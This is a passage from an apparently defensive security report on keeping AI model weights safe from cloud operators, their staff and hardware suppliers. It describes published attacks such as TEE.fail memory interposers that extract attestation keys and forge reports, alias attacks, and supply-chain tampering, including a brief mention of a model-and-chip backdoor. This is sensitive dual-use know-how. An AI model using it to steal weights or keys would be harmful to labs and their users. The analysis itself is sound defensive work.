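- **Staff could not build a tool to look unnoticed.** Servers refuse unsigned code, nobody can sign code alone, and the people who review changes are good enough to recognize a backdoor.

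"Unnoticed" can mean unnoticed by the cloud company's staff or by its customer, the lab. A rogue engineer has to hide a new tool from colleagues, and internal controls can catch the engineer. If the company itself decides to build the tool, or a government orders it to, the colleagues already know and the tool only has to be hidden from the lab. In that case, the lab needs evidence that it can check for itself.

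### How AWS Nitro removes the login

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes the most detailed claims about staff access. It launched its Nitro System in 2017, and all the virtual machine types it has introduced since early 2018 run on Nitro.

On a conventional server, the management software that administrators log in to shares the main processor with customers' virtual machines. Nitro moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards with their own processors. The Nitro Controller is the only gateway between the server and the control plane, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. A security chip blocks unauthorized changes to the server's firmware. The hypervisor that remains on the main processor does little except allocate processor time and memory, and it has no command line or remote login.

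AWS staff maintain the server through a short list of administrative commands, none of which can read customer data or move a customer's memory to another machine. The design also has no emergency override. These limits make some faults harder to fix, because AWS cannot debug subtle problems on the production server and has to reproduce them with the customer on separate test hardware.

The restrictions also apply to AI servers. According to AWSInsider (2024), AWS stated in 2024 that no employee has a mechanism to access data that customers send to a GPU or to Amazon's own Trainium chips. The company gave model weights as an example of data that an infrastructure operator must be unable to access. AWS's servers with NVIDIA's GB300 platform also run on Nitro, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

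AWS lists only some of its services, including its virtual machines, key management service and managed Kubernetes service, as giving its operators no technical means of access. For staff access more generally, it describes time-limited permissions, logging, and approval by several people for sensitive operations. Those controls support only the claim that staff are not permitted to look, so a lab should encrypt its weights before giving them to any service that relies on those controls.

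### The contract

AWS added the restriction to its standard service terms in May 2023 (AWS, 2023) and kept it in the May 2026 version (AWS, 2026). In the clause, AWS promises that its staff have "no technical means or APIs" to read, copy or change customer content on a Nitro machine or on an encrypted storage volume attached to one.

The clause describes the present and does not commit AWS to never building such a means. It also gives customers no right to inspect a server, and it does not cover unencrypted volumes, which customers can still choose. Elsewhere in the terms, AWS reserves the right to remove content without notice if it considers the content prohibited, for example under a government order. The lab therefore still trusts AWS for availability.

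### Who could build a new tool

Whether an employee could add a way in depends on how AWS changes the host software. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes the process:

1. At least one other team member or stakeholder reviews each change, as does an experienced engineer from a special review program. Significant changes also get a security review.
2. Automated checks run that nobody can bypass.
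3. An automated pipeline builds the software and signs it with a key that only the pipeline can use. The pipeline logs every signature.
4. A deployment system installs the software in waves across data centers and reverses the change if servers behave abnormally.

A rogue engineer would have to fool the reviewers or break into the pipeline. If two reviewers each had an independent 30 percent chance of missing a well-disguised backdoor, one attempt would succeed 9 percent of the time. Ten attempts would have a 61 percent chance of at least one success, but the engineer could keep trying only if the reviewers mistook every backdoor they caught for an honest bug. The process is a serious obstacle to one dishonest employee but a much weaker one to AWS as a company, because AWS appoints the reviewers and owns the pipeline.

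### NCC Group's design review

AWS hired NCC Group, the security firm that also reviewed Caliptra, in late 2022 to examine Nitro's administrative interface. The firm did the work in early 2023 and released its conclusions that May with Redford's *Public Report* (2023). The review covered seven claims, which Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists in full:

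- Staff have no mechanism to log in to the host.
- No administrative command can access customer content on the host.
- Staff have no mechanism to access content in a server's own storage or on encrypted volumes.
- Staff have no mechanism to access encrypted data in transit over the network.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorization.
- AWS logs every use of those commands.
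- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

NCC Group found that the design fully supported all seven claims and had no gaps that would undermine them. It also judged that the system limits the damage an authorized insider could do. Staff need a short-lived token for each task, and quotas cap how many servers one person can affect. AWS aimed to limit the harm a malicious insider could do to about that of a minor hardware failure.

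The review's method was much narrower than its conclusion suggests. In *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the report's German edition, Redford and Kuan (2023) write that they interviewed senior Nitro engineers and read design documents, including internal ones that AWS showed them on its own system. They did no practical testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had implemented any component. The hypervisor, the cards and their firmware, the wider control plane and physical security were out of scope. They say they cannot vouch that what AWS told them was accurate or that the implementation matches the design.

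A design review can therefore show that a system would keep staff out if AWS built it as described, but not that any running server matches the description. Many serious flaws arise where a running system departs from its design. Microsoft, for example, meant the key that Storm-0558 stole to work only for consumer accounts. Its email service did not enforce that limit, and a review of the design alone would not have revealed this.

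Redford and Kuan also conclude that the development process gives a malicious insider no opportunity to slip in unauthorized functions. Interviews and documents are not enough to support such a strong conclusion. The review, from early 2023, also predates the GB300 servers and the largest change to Nitro's hypervisor.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

The hypervisor has long been the part of Nitro that customers had to trust. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits' analysis of an AWS product for isolating sensitive programs, likewise states that users must assume the hypervisor works correctly and is not malicious. AWS has since reduced the amount of code this assumption covers with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which became generally available in June 2026 on all virtual machines that use Graviton5, AWS's newest server processor.

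The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program written in Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. It sits beneath the main hypervisor and controls the tables that translate each virtual machine's addresses into physical memory, which determines the memory each program can reach (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The main hypervisor must now go through the engine to start, run or stop a customer's virtual machine, and it cannot access the machine's contents directly. Intel writes the TDX module, which does a similar job, whereas AWS writes both the engine and the hypervisor that the engine restrains.

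AWS's engineers wrote a mathematical model of the engine and proved statements about it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The model and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and have since grown to about 330,000. According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, they establish three kinds of property:

- **Functional correctness.** Each verified operation does what its specification requires. It always finishes, never crashes and never reads or writes memory outside its bounds.
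- **Confidentiality.** Take two runs of the system that differ only in one virtual machine's private data. An observer who watches the rest of the system cannot tell the runs apart, except through information that the rules allow the machine to release.
- **Integrity.** Operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of another.

The best precedent is seL4, a small operating system core with a proof of similar size. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that seL4's developers have found no bugs in the verified parts.

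The proof still assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, as Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. It also depends on an accurate model of the processor and a specification that captures what customers mean by isolation. A flaw in the processor itself could break the isolation without contradicting the proof.

The verification is also incomplete. Chong and colleagues have verified the main operations for managing virtual machines and part of the handling of memory faults, but not yet the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices. The missing PCI verification matters for AI because accelerators normally connect to the server as PCI devices.

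### Whether AI servers use the engine

AWS has announced the engine only for Graviton5 machines and has not said that any accelerator server uses it. The announcement does not cover the GB300 servers, which have NVIDIA's own Grace processors, or the eight B200s in the running example, which are attached to Intel processors.

It is less clear whether the proof covers Trainium servers. AWS describes Graviton as their host processor without giving the generation. AWS launched its Trainium3 servers in December 2025 (*Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training*, 2025), about half a year before the engine became generally available. A lab should ask AWS which processor its servers use and whether the engine is active. Until AWS answers, the lab should assume that the proof does not apply to its weights.

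Even on a Graviton5 machine, the proof mainly supports the claim that staff cannot look at customer data with existing tools. AWS could sign and install a different engine, which a proof about the old source code would not prevent.

### Approving and logging staff access

Other operators still let staff access customer data but give customers some control over that access. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or reject an engineer's request to see their data, typically during a support case. Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google staff accessed and why, and its companion product, Access Approval, lets them approve or reject access beforehand.

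Approval is stronger than logging, since a lab that learns from a log that its weights were stolen cannot get them back. But Microsoft does not send a Lockbox request for legal demands or for some emergencies, and Google leaves out log entries that the law forbids it to disclose. Both tools therefore fail against a secret government order. They also do not protect against an attacker who uses forged credentials to pose as the customer's own administrator.

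AWS limits its support staff to documented roles that a customer can disable, and it records any use of those roles in the customer's log. AWS itself runs the software that enforces the limit and writes the log, as Microsoft and Google do with their tools. These tools reduce how much a customer has to trust individual employees, but not how much it has to trust the operator.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

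How well approval works also depends on whether the approver understands the request. In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers were not allowed to access the systems directly, so they gave instructions to US staff with security clearances, whom Microsoft called digital escorts, and the escorts entered the commands.

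Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. One told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but could not really tell whether they did. An engineer could have disguised a harmful script as a routine repair, and the log would have recorded an authorized American running an approved command.

The arrangement had lasted for about a decade, yet a former chief information officer of the department was surprised to learn of it. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department mentioned escorts but not engineers in China. Within days of the first report, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the department's cloud systems. ProPublica did not establish that anyone had misused the access, but the case shows that a rule about who may access a system can be formally followed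 while someone else decides what is done on it.

A lab should therefore ask who writes the commands as well as who enters them. If an operator asks the lab to approve a repair, the lab needs an engineer who can read the script, and it should refuse any request that none of its staff understand.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple lets outsiders examine the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, announced in 2024, which run AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The servers protect users' data from Apple's own administrators, but the same method would also work for protecting a lab's model weights from a cloud provider.

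Apple left remote login and interactive debugging out of the server software. A rogue administrator could still install a build with a debugging tool, but users' devices would refuse to use that server unless Apple had published the build in its public log. Researchers can run the published software on a Mac to look for flaws, and Apple has released the source code of some security-critical parts.

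Apple also routes requests through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's IP address. An attacker who had taken over one server therefore could not easily direct a chosen user's requests to it.

Apple's system comes closer than Nitro to showing customers that staff could not build a tool unnoticed. But as of December 2025, Apple's builds were not fully reproducible, so outsiders had to analyze the finished programs instead of relying on the published source code. Apple also designs the chips that report the measurements, so users have no other company to rely on if Apple's keys produce a false report.

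### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's TPUs and uses attestation and encryption to prevent Google's staff from seeing requests. At launch, Google had not published the source code, but it released results from a review by NCC Group.

Unlike the Nitro review, this one found specific flaws. A timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses could reveal who they were under some conditions, though Google considered the risk low because so many people share the system. Faults in the attestation code could let an attacker disrupt the service or carry out other attacks. NCC Group judged that Google had robustly limited the exposure of user data, unless Google as a whole organization decided to expose it.

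That exception matters to a lab worried about its operator. The design limits what individual employees can do, but Google still makes the chips, writes the software and runs the data centers.

Trail of Bits reviewed a comparable service, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, and rated its lack of reproducible builds a high-severity finding because changing a single instruction could create a backdoor.

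### Ranking the evidence

*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a talk by an Amazon engineer, cites four documents in support of AWS's claims: the service terms, a paper on the security design, NCC Group's review and a paper on the Isolation Engine. AWS paid for NCC Group's review and wrote the other three. All four may be accurate, but a lab that doubts AWS can confirm little of what they contain.

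The table ranks types of evidence by how much an outsider can confirm without the operator's help, starting with the most.

| Evidence | What an outsider can confirm | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public log combined with attestation | The server reports a build that anyone can examine, and a secret build would fail the check | The chip's maker, and that somebody examines the builds |
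| Attestation | A certified chip reports particular software on this server now | The chip's maker, and that the software is safe |
| Published proof | The proof is valid and the specification makes sense | The assumptions, and that servers run the proved code |
| Published design review | An outside firm found the described design sound | The description, and that servers match it |
| Audit | An outside firm issued a report | The auditor's samples, and the records the operator supplied |
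| Contract | The operator made the promise | That the operator keeps it |

The top two rows assume that a company other than the operator makes the chip and that the lab checks the evidence itself. AWS has offered attestation of the software on its virtual machines since 2025, but AWS's own system produces the evidence. This attestation can help a lab detect changes to the lab's software, but it is weak evidence about what AWS itself does.

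A public log without attestation would rank much lower, because nothing would tie its entries to a running server. AWS's proof does not yet belong in the third row either, because outsiders have only AWS's description of it, which is evidence of about the same strength as a design document. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. A laptop could then check the version of about a quarter of a million lines in half an hour, but reading the specification to see whether it means what AWS says would take far longer.

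The design review and the audit rank almost equally as evidence because an outsider cannot repeat either. The review ranks slightly higher because readers can examine its scope and reasoning, while operators often share detailed audit reports only in confidence. However, an audit can be better evidence of daily practice, since auditors may sample real access records that a design reviewer never sees.

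A lab that uses Nitro without separate confidential computing must still trust AWS's staff, though less than it otherwise would. The design probably stops an ordinary employee from reading the weights, and one dishonest engineer would find it hard to remove that protection. If AWS deliberately changed the design, however, the lab would have no independent way to detect it. Confidential computing on another company's chips moves most of that trust to the chip vendor, at least for software attacks by staff, but technicians who can open the server are a separate problem.

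## Physical access to the servers

Confidential computing relies on the processor and the GPU to keep secrets from software. A technician who opens the server can attach equipment to the wires between the chips and bypass the restrictions that the chips place on software. Every operator needs technicians to replace failed parts. The lab's software can't detect a device that only reads the signals on those wires, because the device changes nothing the software can measure.

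An operator is better placed than an intruder to carry out a physical attack. The most powerful of the recent attacks requires both physical access and control of the host software, and the operator's staff have both.

### How repeated ciphertext leaks secrets

A confidential virtual machine keeps most of its data on memory modules outside the processor, so the encrypted data travels over exposed wires. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel and AMD encrypt this data deterministically. The same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

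Someone who records this traffic can't decrypt it directly but can see when the same value is written to the same address again. Suppose a program processes a 256-bit secret key four bits at a time, and at each step writes one of 16 values, depending on those bits, to the same address. An attacker can learn which ciphertext stands for which value by making the processor encrypt known data at that address. Each of the program's writes then reveals four bits of the key, and 64 writes reveal all of it.

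The same trick works badly on model weights. The encryption handles 16 bytes at a time, so each block of the running example's 8-bit weights could have any of 2¹²⁸ values, far too many to list. A thief would do better to steal a key and decrypt the weights file. Less direct methods may still recover the weights. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext.

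### Why large memories lack freshness checks

Intel's early SGX chips for PCs did not have this weakness. They kept a counter for each block of memory and included it in the encryption, so that in effect every write used a new key, as *SecScale* (2024) explains. An attacker who could reset the counters to earlier values would defeat the scheme, so the chips arranged them in a tree. Each level protected the one below, and the root stayed inside the processor.

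The tree slowed memory access too much as protected memory grew. According to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), each extra level multiplies the memory that the tree can cover by eight. Intel wanted to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048, which would take four more levels. The processor would have to read those levels from memory whenever it did not already hold a copy. Intel dropped the tree from its server chips, leaving only a small delay from encryption.

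Intel's engineers knew the limits of the new encryption four years before anyone demonstrated the attacks on Intel's servers. In a paper first published in March 2021, Johnson and colleagues wrote that it protects secrecy only if a hardware attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. It does not stop such an attacker from altering memory or restoring old contents. The links between processors in one server carry data but don't store it, and Intel kept encryption with counters and replay protection there.

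Intel also offers an optional mode that stores a 29-bit check value with encrypted data. The value helps detect tampering, but it does not hide repeats in the ciphertext, so on its own it would not stop someone who only eavesdrops.

### Four attacks on server memory

Researchers have attacked this encryption in two ways. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded ciphertext with an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot. BadRAM and Battering RAM created aliases, which are pairs of addresses that lead to the same physical memory. The attacker can then reach protected memory through an address the processor does not guard.

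| Attack | Memory type | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | Brief access to a memory module | About $50 or less | Broke SEV-SNP's isolation and attestation | Firmware updates that look for aliases at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Interposer in the server | Under €50 | Took data from protected memory despite the BadRAM fixes | Out of scope |
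| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Interposer in the server | Up to about $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Interposer and control of the host software | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel certification key, and signing keys from a SEV-SNP machine | Out of scope, and AMD plans no fix |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the cost range for the two DDR4 interposers. Earlier research priced a memory interposition setup at around $170,000, so defenders could once assume that only well-funded laboratories would attempt such an attack.

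Firmware fixes can do little here, as BadRAM and Battering RAM show. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks, says Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. Battering RAM got past those fixes by creating its aliases after the start-up check had finished, as TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) describes. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the newer flaw.

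Intel responded to Battering RAM partly by pointing customers to its multi-key memory encryption, available on some Xeon processors. TDX already uses that encryption, and TEE.fail later extracted a key from a TDX machine.

### What TEE.fail extracted

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack on DDR5 memory, which current servers use. The paper says a hobbyist could assemble the equipment from secondhand parts. The equipment observes only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 for TDX, so attackers also need control of the host software to get the data they want onto that channel.

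On an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, the researchers recorded a single signing operation and recovered the chip's certification key, which is used to certify every attestation key on the machine. With that key, they could approve their own attestation keys and sign reports describing protected machines that did not exist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms.

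The result on AMD was more limited. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone with a probe on the memory wires. Chuang and colleagues used their probe to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, although Unmitigated Risk's timeline credits them with it. On third-generation EPYC chips, the software attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* already yields the secret behind that key.

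The researchers then attacked dstack, a toolkit for running containers under TDX. They combined a forged TDX report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, and the checks accepted both. This let them run two applications, one for programming notebooks and the other a front end for language models, without TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

TEE.fail forged the Intel evidence without breaking the GPU. A key service that relied on the same pair of reports would therefore release the weights key to an unprotected machine.

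Better protection for the attestation keys would not solve the problem. In another test, Chuang and colleagues extracted an application's private key directly from its protected memory, without using the attestation keys. The virtual machine in the running example also has a private key, which it uses to decrypt the key service's reply. If that key is the same elliptic-curve type, an attacker with an interposer might recover it and read the reply.

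### One key, any number of machines

A thief can buy a server of the same model as the lab's rented ones and extract its certification key on a workbench, without attacking the rented servers.

The thief can then write a report that lists the lab's approved software, current firmware and the thief's own public key, and sign it with the stolen key. The lab's key service finds a valid certificate and the right hashes, so it encrypts the weights key for the thief. A dishonest employee of the operator could supply the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key service, so nobody has to enter the lab's server room.

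The stolen key keeps working on any number of computers until the vendor learns of the theft and revokes it. Attestation can't reveal the problem because, as *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out, it shows what code is running but not where. A remote lab therefore can't tell a guarded server from one on a workbench.

### Tying a chip to an owner or a building

Attestation evidence contains an identifier unique to each processor. Several proposals have someone vouch for that identifier or for the machine it belongs to.

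| Proposal | Who vouches | What the proof covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys (VLEK) | AMD, for registered cloud providers | The report came from that provider | SEV-SNP only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or a company acting for it | A named company owns the machine | SGX and TDX only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization, for its own machines | The organization manages the machine | Relies on the organization's guards |
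| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | The virtual machine runs on the provider's hardware | Slower, and adds the TPM to the TCB |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organizations, by majority vote | The chip is at a recorded location | Members have to inspect machines in person or gather other costly evidence |

Most of these proposals identify an organization, not a building. In Intel's version, a signed statement names the owner, and the lab's verifier matches it against the attestation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) provides no way to withdraw a single statement. Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default, so a server could change owners while its old statement is still valid. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods and a factory reset on sale,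 which gives the machine a new identity.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets the organization itself revoke a machine and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. Rezabek and colleagues' design needs a TPM signature, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible for a lab that checks a server once before loading a terabyte of weights.

Schemes that accept keys only from a list of known chips work against an attacker who extracts a key from a chip in their own lab. The vendor's certificate ties the key to that chip, whose identifier is not on the list. The attacker would instead have to extract a key from one of the listed servers, which means getting past its guards.

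But the schemes don't work against the people who run the listed servers. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider would not attack its own hardware because the damage to its reputation would outweigh the gain. That is plausible for the company, but a bribed technician wouldn't bear that damage, and a government order might override the company's concern for its reputation. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes Intel's endorsements as specifically addressing physical attacks, but they address only attacks outside the owner's premises.

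A lab's own list of approved chips is more useful if its staff visit the data center, inspect each server and record the processor and GPU identifiers themselves. An independent auditor could also do this. *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025), a draft that expired in November 2025, proposed a format for facts that a device can't establish about itself. Whoever makes the visit, the lab knows where each server was that day, but it still needs some assurance that nobody has moved or opened the server since.

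### GPU memory, links and emissions

All four attacks targeted the main processor's memory. A GPU's memory is stacked inside the same package as the chip, with no slot for an interposer and no exposed wires on the board. This probably stops a technician with a few minutes and a cheap interposer. But an attacker who did get a probe into the package would find the weights unencrypted.

There appears to be no public test of how hard that would be on a data-center GPU. The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires tamper protection for an accelerator's compute cores and for memory that holds unencrypted data, rather than relying on packaging.

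The links between GPUs are easier to reach, and Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not encrypt them, so an attacker could tap them. Blackwell does encrypt its links, but no outside group seems to have tested that encryption with a physical probe. Such a test is worth running because TEE.fail succeeded against Intel's memory even though it was encrypted. A lab should ask NVIDIA whether the same data ever produces the same ciphertext on Blackwell's links.

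Electronics also give off radio signals and draw power in patterns that depend on the data they process. Governments shield rooms that hold classified computers for this reason. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much an eight-GPU server leaks about its weights or keys in these ways.

As with the software attacks, keys are probably a greater worry than weights. If emissions leaked 1 kilobyte per second, a thief would need about 32 years to collect a terabyte of weights but 0.03 seconds to collect a 32-byte key.

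### The vendors' position and SL5's attacker

Intel and AMD both say their products don't promise to stop attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company therefore plans no mitigation. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the encryption engine in existing processors. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

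The vendors have a reasonable case for excluding these attacks. Most cloud customers worry more about remote hackers and rogue administrators than about probes on a circuit board, and few would accept much slower memory to stop such probes. The vendors also published the exclusion before the attacks appeared. Memory encryption still helps against simpler physical theft, such as removing a memory module and reading it elsewhere.

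For a lab that distrusts its operator, however, the exclusion removes much of the protection it expected. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that users have to trust the physical location of the host. Intel similarly told customers to protect their machines physically. On a rented server, only the operator can do that, so the lab still has to trust the operator.

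Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker that SL5 is meant to stop as an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with physical intrusion among its methods. The equipment for TEE.fail would cost $1,000, which even a disgruntled technician could afford, and SL3 should already stop that kind of attacker. RAND's SL4 requires a TEE that resists physical attacks. A server processor can't meet that requirement by itself if its maker excludes physical attacks from its threat model, so the lab has to rely on the physical security of the room around the server.

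### Measures the operator runs

Most data centers already have locked cages, cameras, guards and visitor logs. When the operator runs these controls, they can stop outsiders and deter employees, but they don't exclude the operator, which issues the badges, employs the guards and stores the recordings.

A two-person rule has the same weakness if both people work for the operator. It makes theft harder for one dishonest technician, who has to deceive or recruit a colleague, but it does nothing if a manager orders both of them to install a device.

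The usefulness of a tamper sensor depends on who receives the alarm. Many servers can report that someone has opened the case, but if the report goes through the BMC, the operator can suppress it. An alarm that only sends a message may also arrive too late, since a thief who already has the key can use it elsewhere. These controls are still worth demanding, because with them the lab has to trust only the people who manage the controls, rather than every technician in the building.

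### Measures that exclude the operator

To keep the operator's staff out, the lab has to control who enters the server room. It can rent a separate room, install its own locks and alarms, and employ its own guards. The draft standard requires two authorized people to be present in any area with access to protected weights, and one of them must escort anyone without the highest clearance, including vendors' repair staff. Interlocking double doors stop an intruder from following an employee in.

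Guarding the servers is expensive for a small site but costs little compared with the price of a large cluster. One post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so keeping two guards on duty takes at least nine people, before holidays and sick leave. The guards need enough training to recognize a part that doesn't belong in a server, or they need an engineer with them who can. Otherwise, a technician could fit an interposer while they watch.

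The lab can also require an inspection after any downtime. Fitting an interposer between a module and its slot normally means switching the server off, which erases the weights from GPU memory. The server then needs the key again, and the lab's key service can withhold it until lab staff have opened the server and compared it with photographs from the first inspection. Servers therefore stay unavailable after every power failure until staff have inspected them. The comparison also can't reveal anything fitted before the first inspection, during manufacture or delivery.

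A stronger tamper sensor would erase the keys and cut power to the GPUs as soon as someone breached the enclosure. If the lab controls the sensor and its firmware, the operator could then destroy the service but would have trouble stealing from it. False alarms would stop the model, and a skilled attacker might find a way in that the sensor doesn't cover. Payment companies have long kept keys in small devices that work this way, but an eight-GPU server is much harder to seal because it needs frequent repairs and large openings for cooling.

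Shielded racks address a different danger, which is that signals can leak from the equipment. Thiergart and colleagues require racks shielded to a US National Security Agency specification for systems that process the most sensitive models. They also call for filtered power, a ban on wireless devices, and hardened or alarmed conduit for cables that leave the protected area. Shielding works even when the operator's staff are in the next room, but it doesn't protect against someone who opens the rack. The lab should have its own specialists test the shielding, since a badly fitted door or cable can let signals out.

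A lab that rents ordinary cloud machines can use almost none of these lab-run measures, because it shares rooms, technicians and often hardware with other customers. For those machines, trust in the operator's physical access is "remaining". In a dedicated room with the lab's own locks and guards, that trust is "narrowed" for secrecy, and part of it has moved to the guards. For availability, it is "remaining" in both cases.

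## Hardware supply before delivery

Many companies handle a server before it reaches the data center, and comparing it with photographs taken on arrival won't reveal earlier alterations. NIST, the US standards agency, lists counterfeiting, tampering, theft and the insertion of unexpected hardware among the risks of such supply chains.

### From chip design to the rack

In the running example, NVIDIA designs the server's eight B200 accelerators. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, and a packaging plant joins them to stacks of memory from other companies. Board factories solder the packages and many smaller parts onto circuit boards. A server maker combines the boards with processors, network cards and power supplies, and carriers deliver the finished server to the operator.

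| Stage | Who could alter the hardware | Later check that might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The designer's engineers, or suppliers of design software and circuit blocks | Review of the design before manufacture |
| Fabrication | Factory staff, or anyone who can change the layout files | Electrical tests, or imaging that destroys the chip |
| Packaging | The packaging plant or the memory makers | Electrical tests and X-rays |
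| Board assembly | The board factory or its part suppliers | X-rays and comparison with a reference board |
| Server integration | The server maker's staff and contractors | Signed component list and firmware hashes |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouse staff, customs officers or thieves | Seals, tamper switches and inspection on arrival |
| Installation | The operator's technicians | Inspection by the lab's own staff |

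A change to the chip design affects every B200, including those sold to buyers the attacker doesn't care about. Tampering in a warehouse affects only a few servers, but the attacker may be able to read their destination on the box.

Attackers late in the supply chain can add or swap parts but probably can't change the circuits inside the accelerator chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security circuits inside AI chips, notes that the features on advanced chips are too small for most common circuit-editing tools.

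### Altered chip designs

There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has hidden a malicious circuit in a data-center accelerator. This is weak reassurance, because few people outside the manufacturers could find one.

The best examples of tampering before delivery come from research. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a factory or circuit supplier altering the part of a chip that multiplies and adds numbers so that it wears out faster. The chip is meant to pass the designer's tests after manufacture and start making errors later. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits an attack between a model and a chip, so the model looks clean until it runs on the altered hardware. It covers specialized chips for small devices and excludes GPUs. Both attacks corrupt a model's results, but a lab worried about theft has more to fear from a circuit that leaks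 keys.

Checking a design before manufacture is slow. According to the survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), engineers still depend on labor-intensive methods such as simulation and model checking, in which software explores the states a circuit can reach. The survey's case study covers one module of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator, while NVIDIA's B200 GPU has about 208 billion transistors.

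*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data center that rival governments would all have to trust. It concludes that nobody knows what would convince those governments that no company in the chip supply chain, such as NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had added a vulnerability. It also says that hardware backdoors aren't necessarily a concern in most security situations, but matter here because the attackers are so capable. For a lab, hardware backdoors are therefore mainly an SL5 problem.

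### Counterfeit and substituted parts

In *AI's hidden attack surface*, Osborne (2026) warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. A fake B200 would be hard to pass off, because it would have to run models at full speed and sign with a key certified by NVIDIA. Memory modules, drives and power components are easier to fake.

The best-documented substitution of AI servers comes from a smuggling case. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that three men diverted servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to hide the diversion from the manufacturer's auditors and US government inspectors. Before the government inspection, cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

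One of the two, a contractor linked to Supermicro, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a co-founder of Supermicro denies the charges.

The replicas were allegedly meant to hide missing servers, not to plant altered ones in a customer's data center. But labs should treat a familiar case and the right serial number as very weak evidence that a server is genuine. Switching on each server and requesting attestation would have exposed the replicas immediately.

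### Added components

The best-known report of an added component is disputed. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on Supermicro server boards during manufacture, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. All three companies denied the report, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by the story, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

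The attack may be practical even though no case has been confirmed. Researchers have extracted keys from server memory using interposers, which are added components that cost under $1,000. A factory worker could fit one as easily as a data-center technician could. An inspector who knows what the memory slots should look like would probably notice an interposer, but a chip buried between the layers of a circuit board would be much harder to find.

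### Interception in transit

The strongest public evidence of covert interception concerns the US government. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal National Security Agency document leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes staff diverting shipments of servers and routers, installing implants, repacking the equipment and sending it on to the intended customers.

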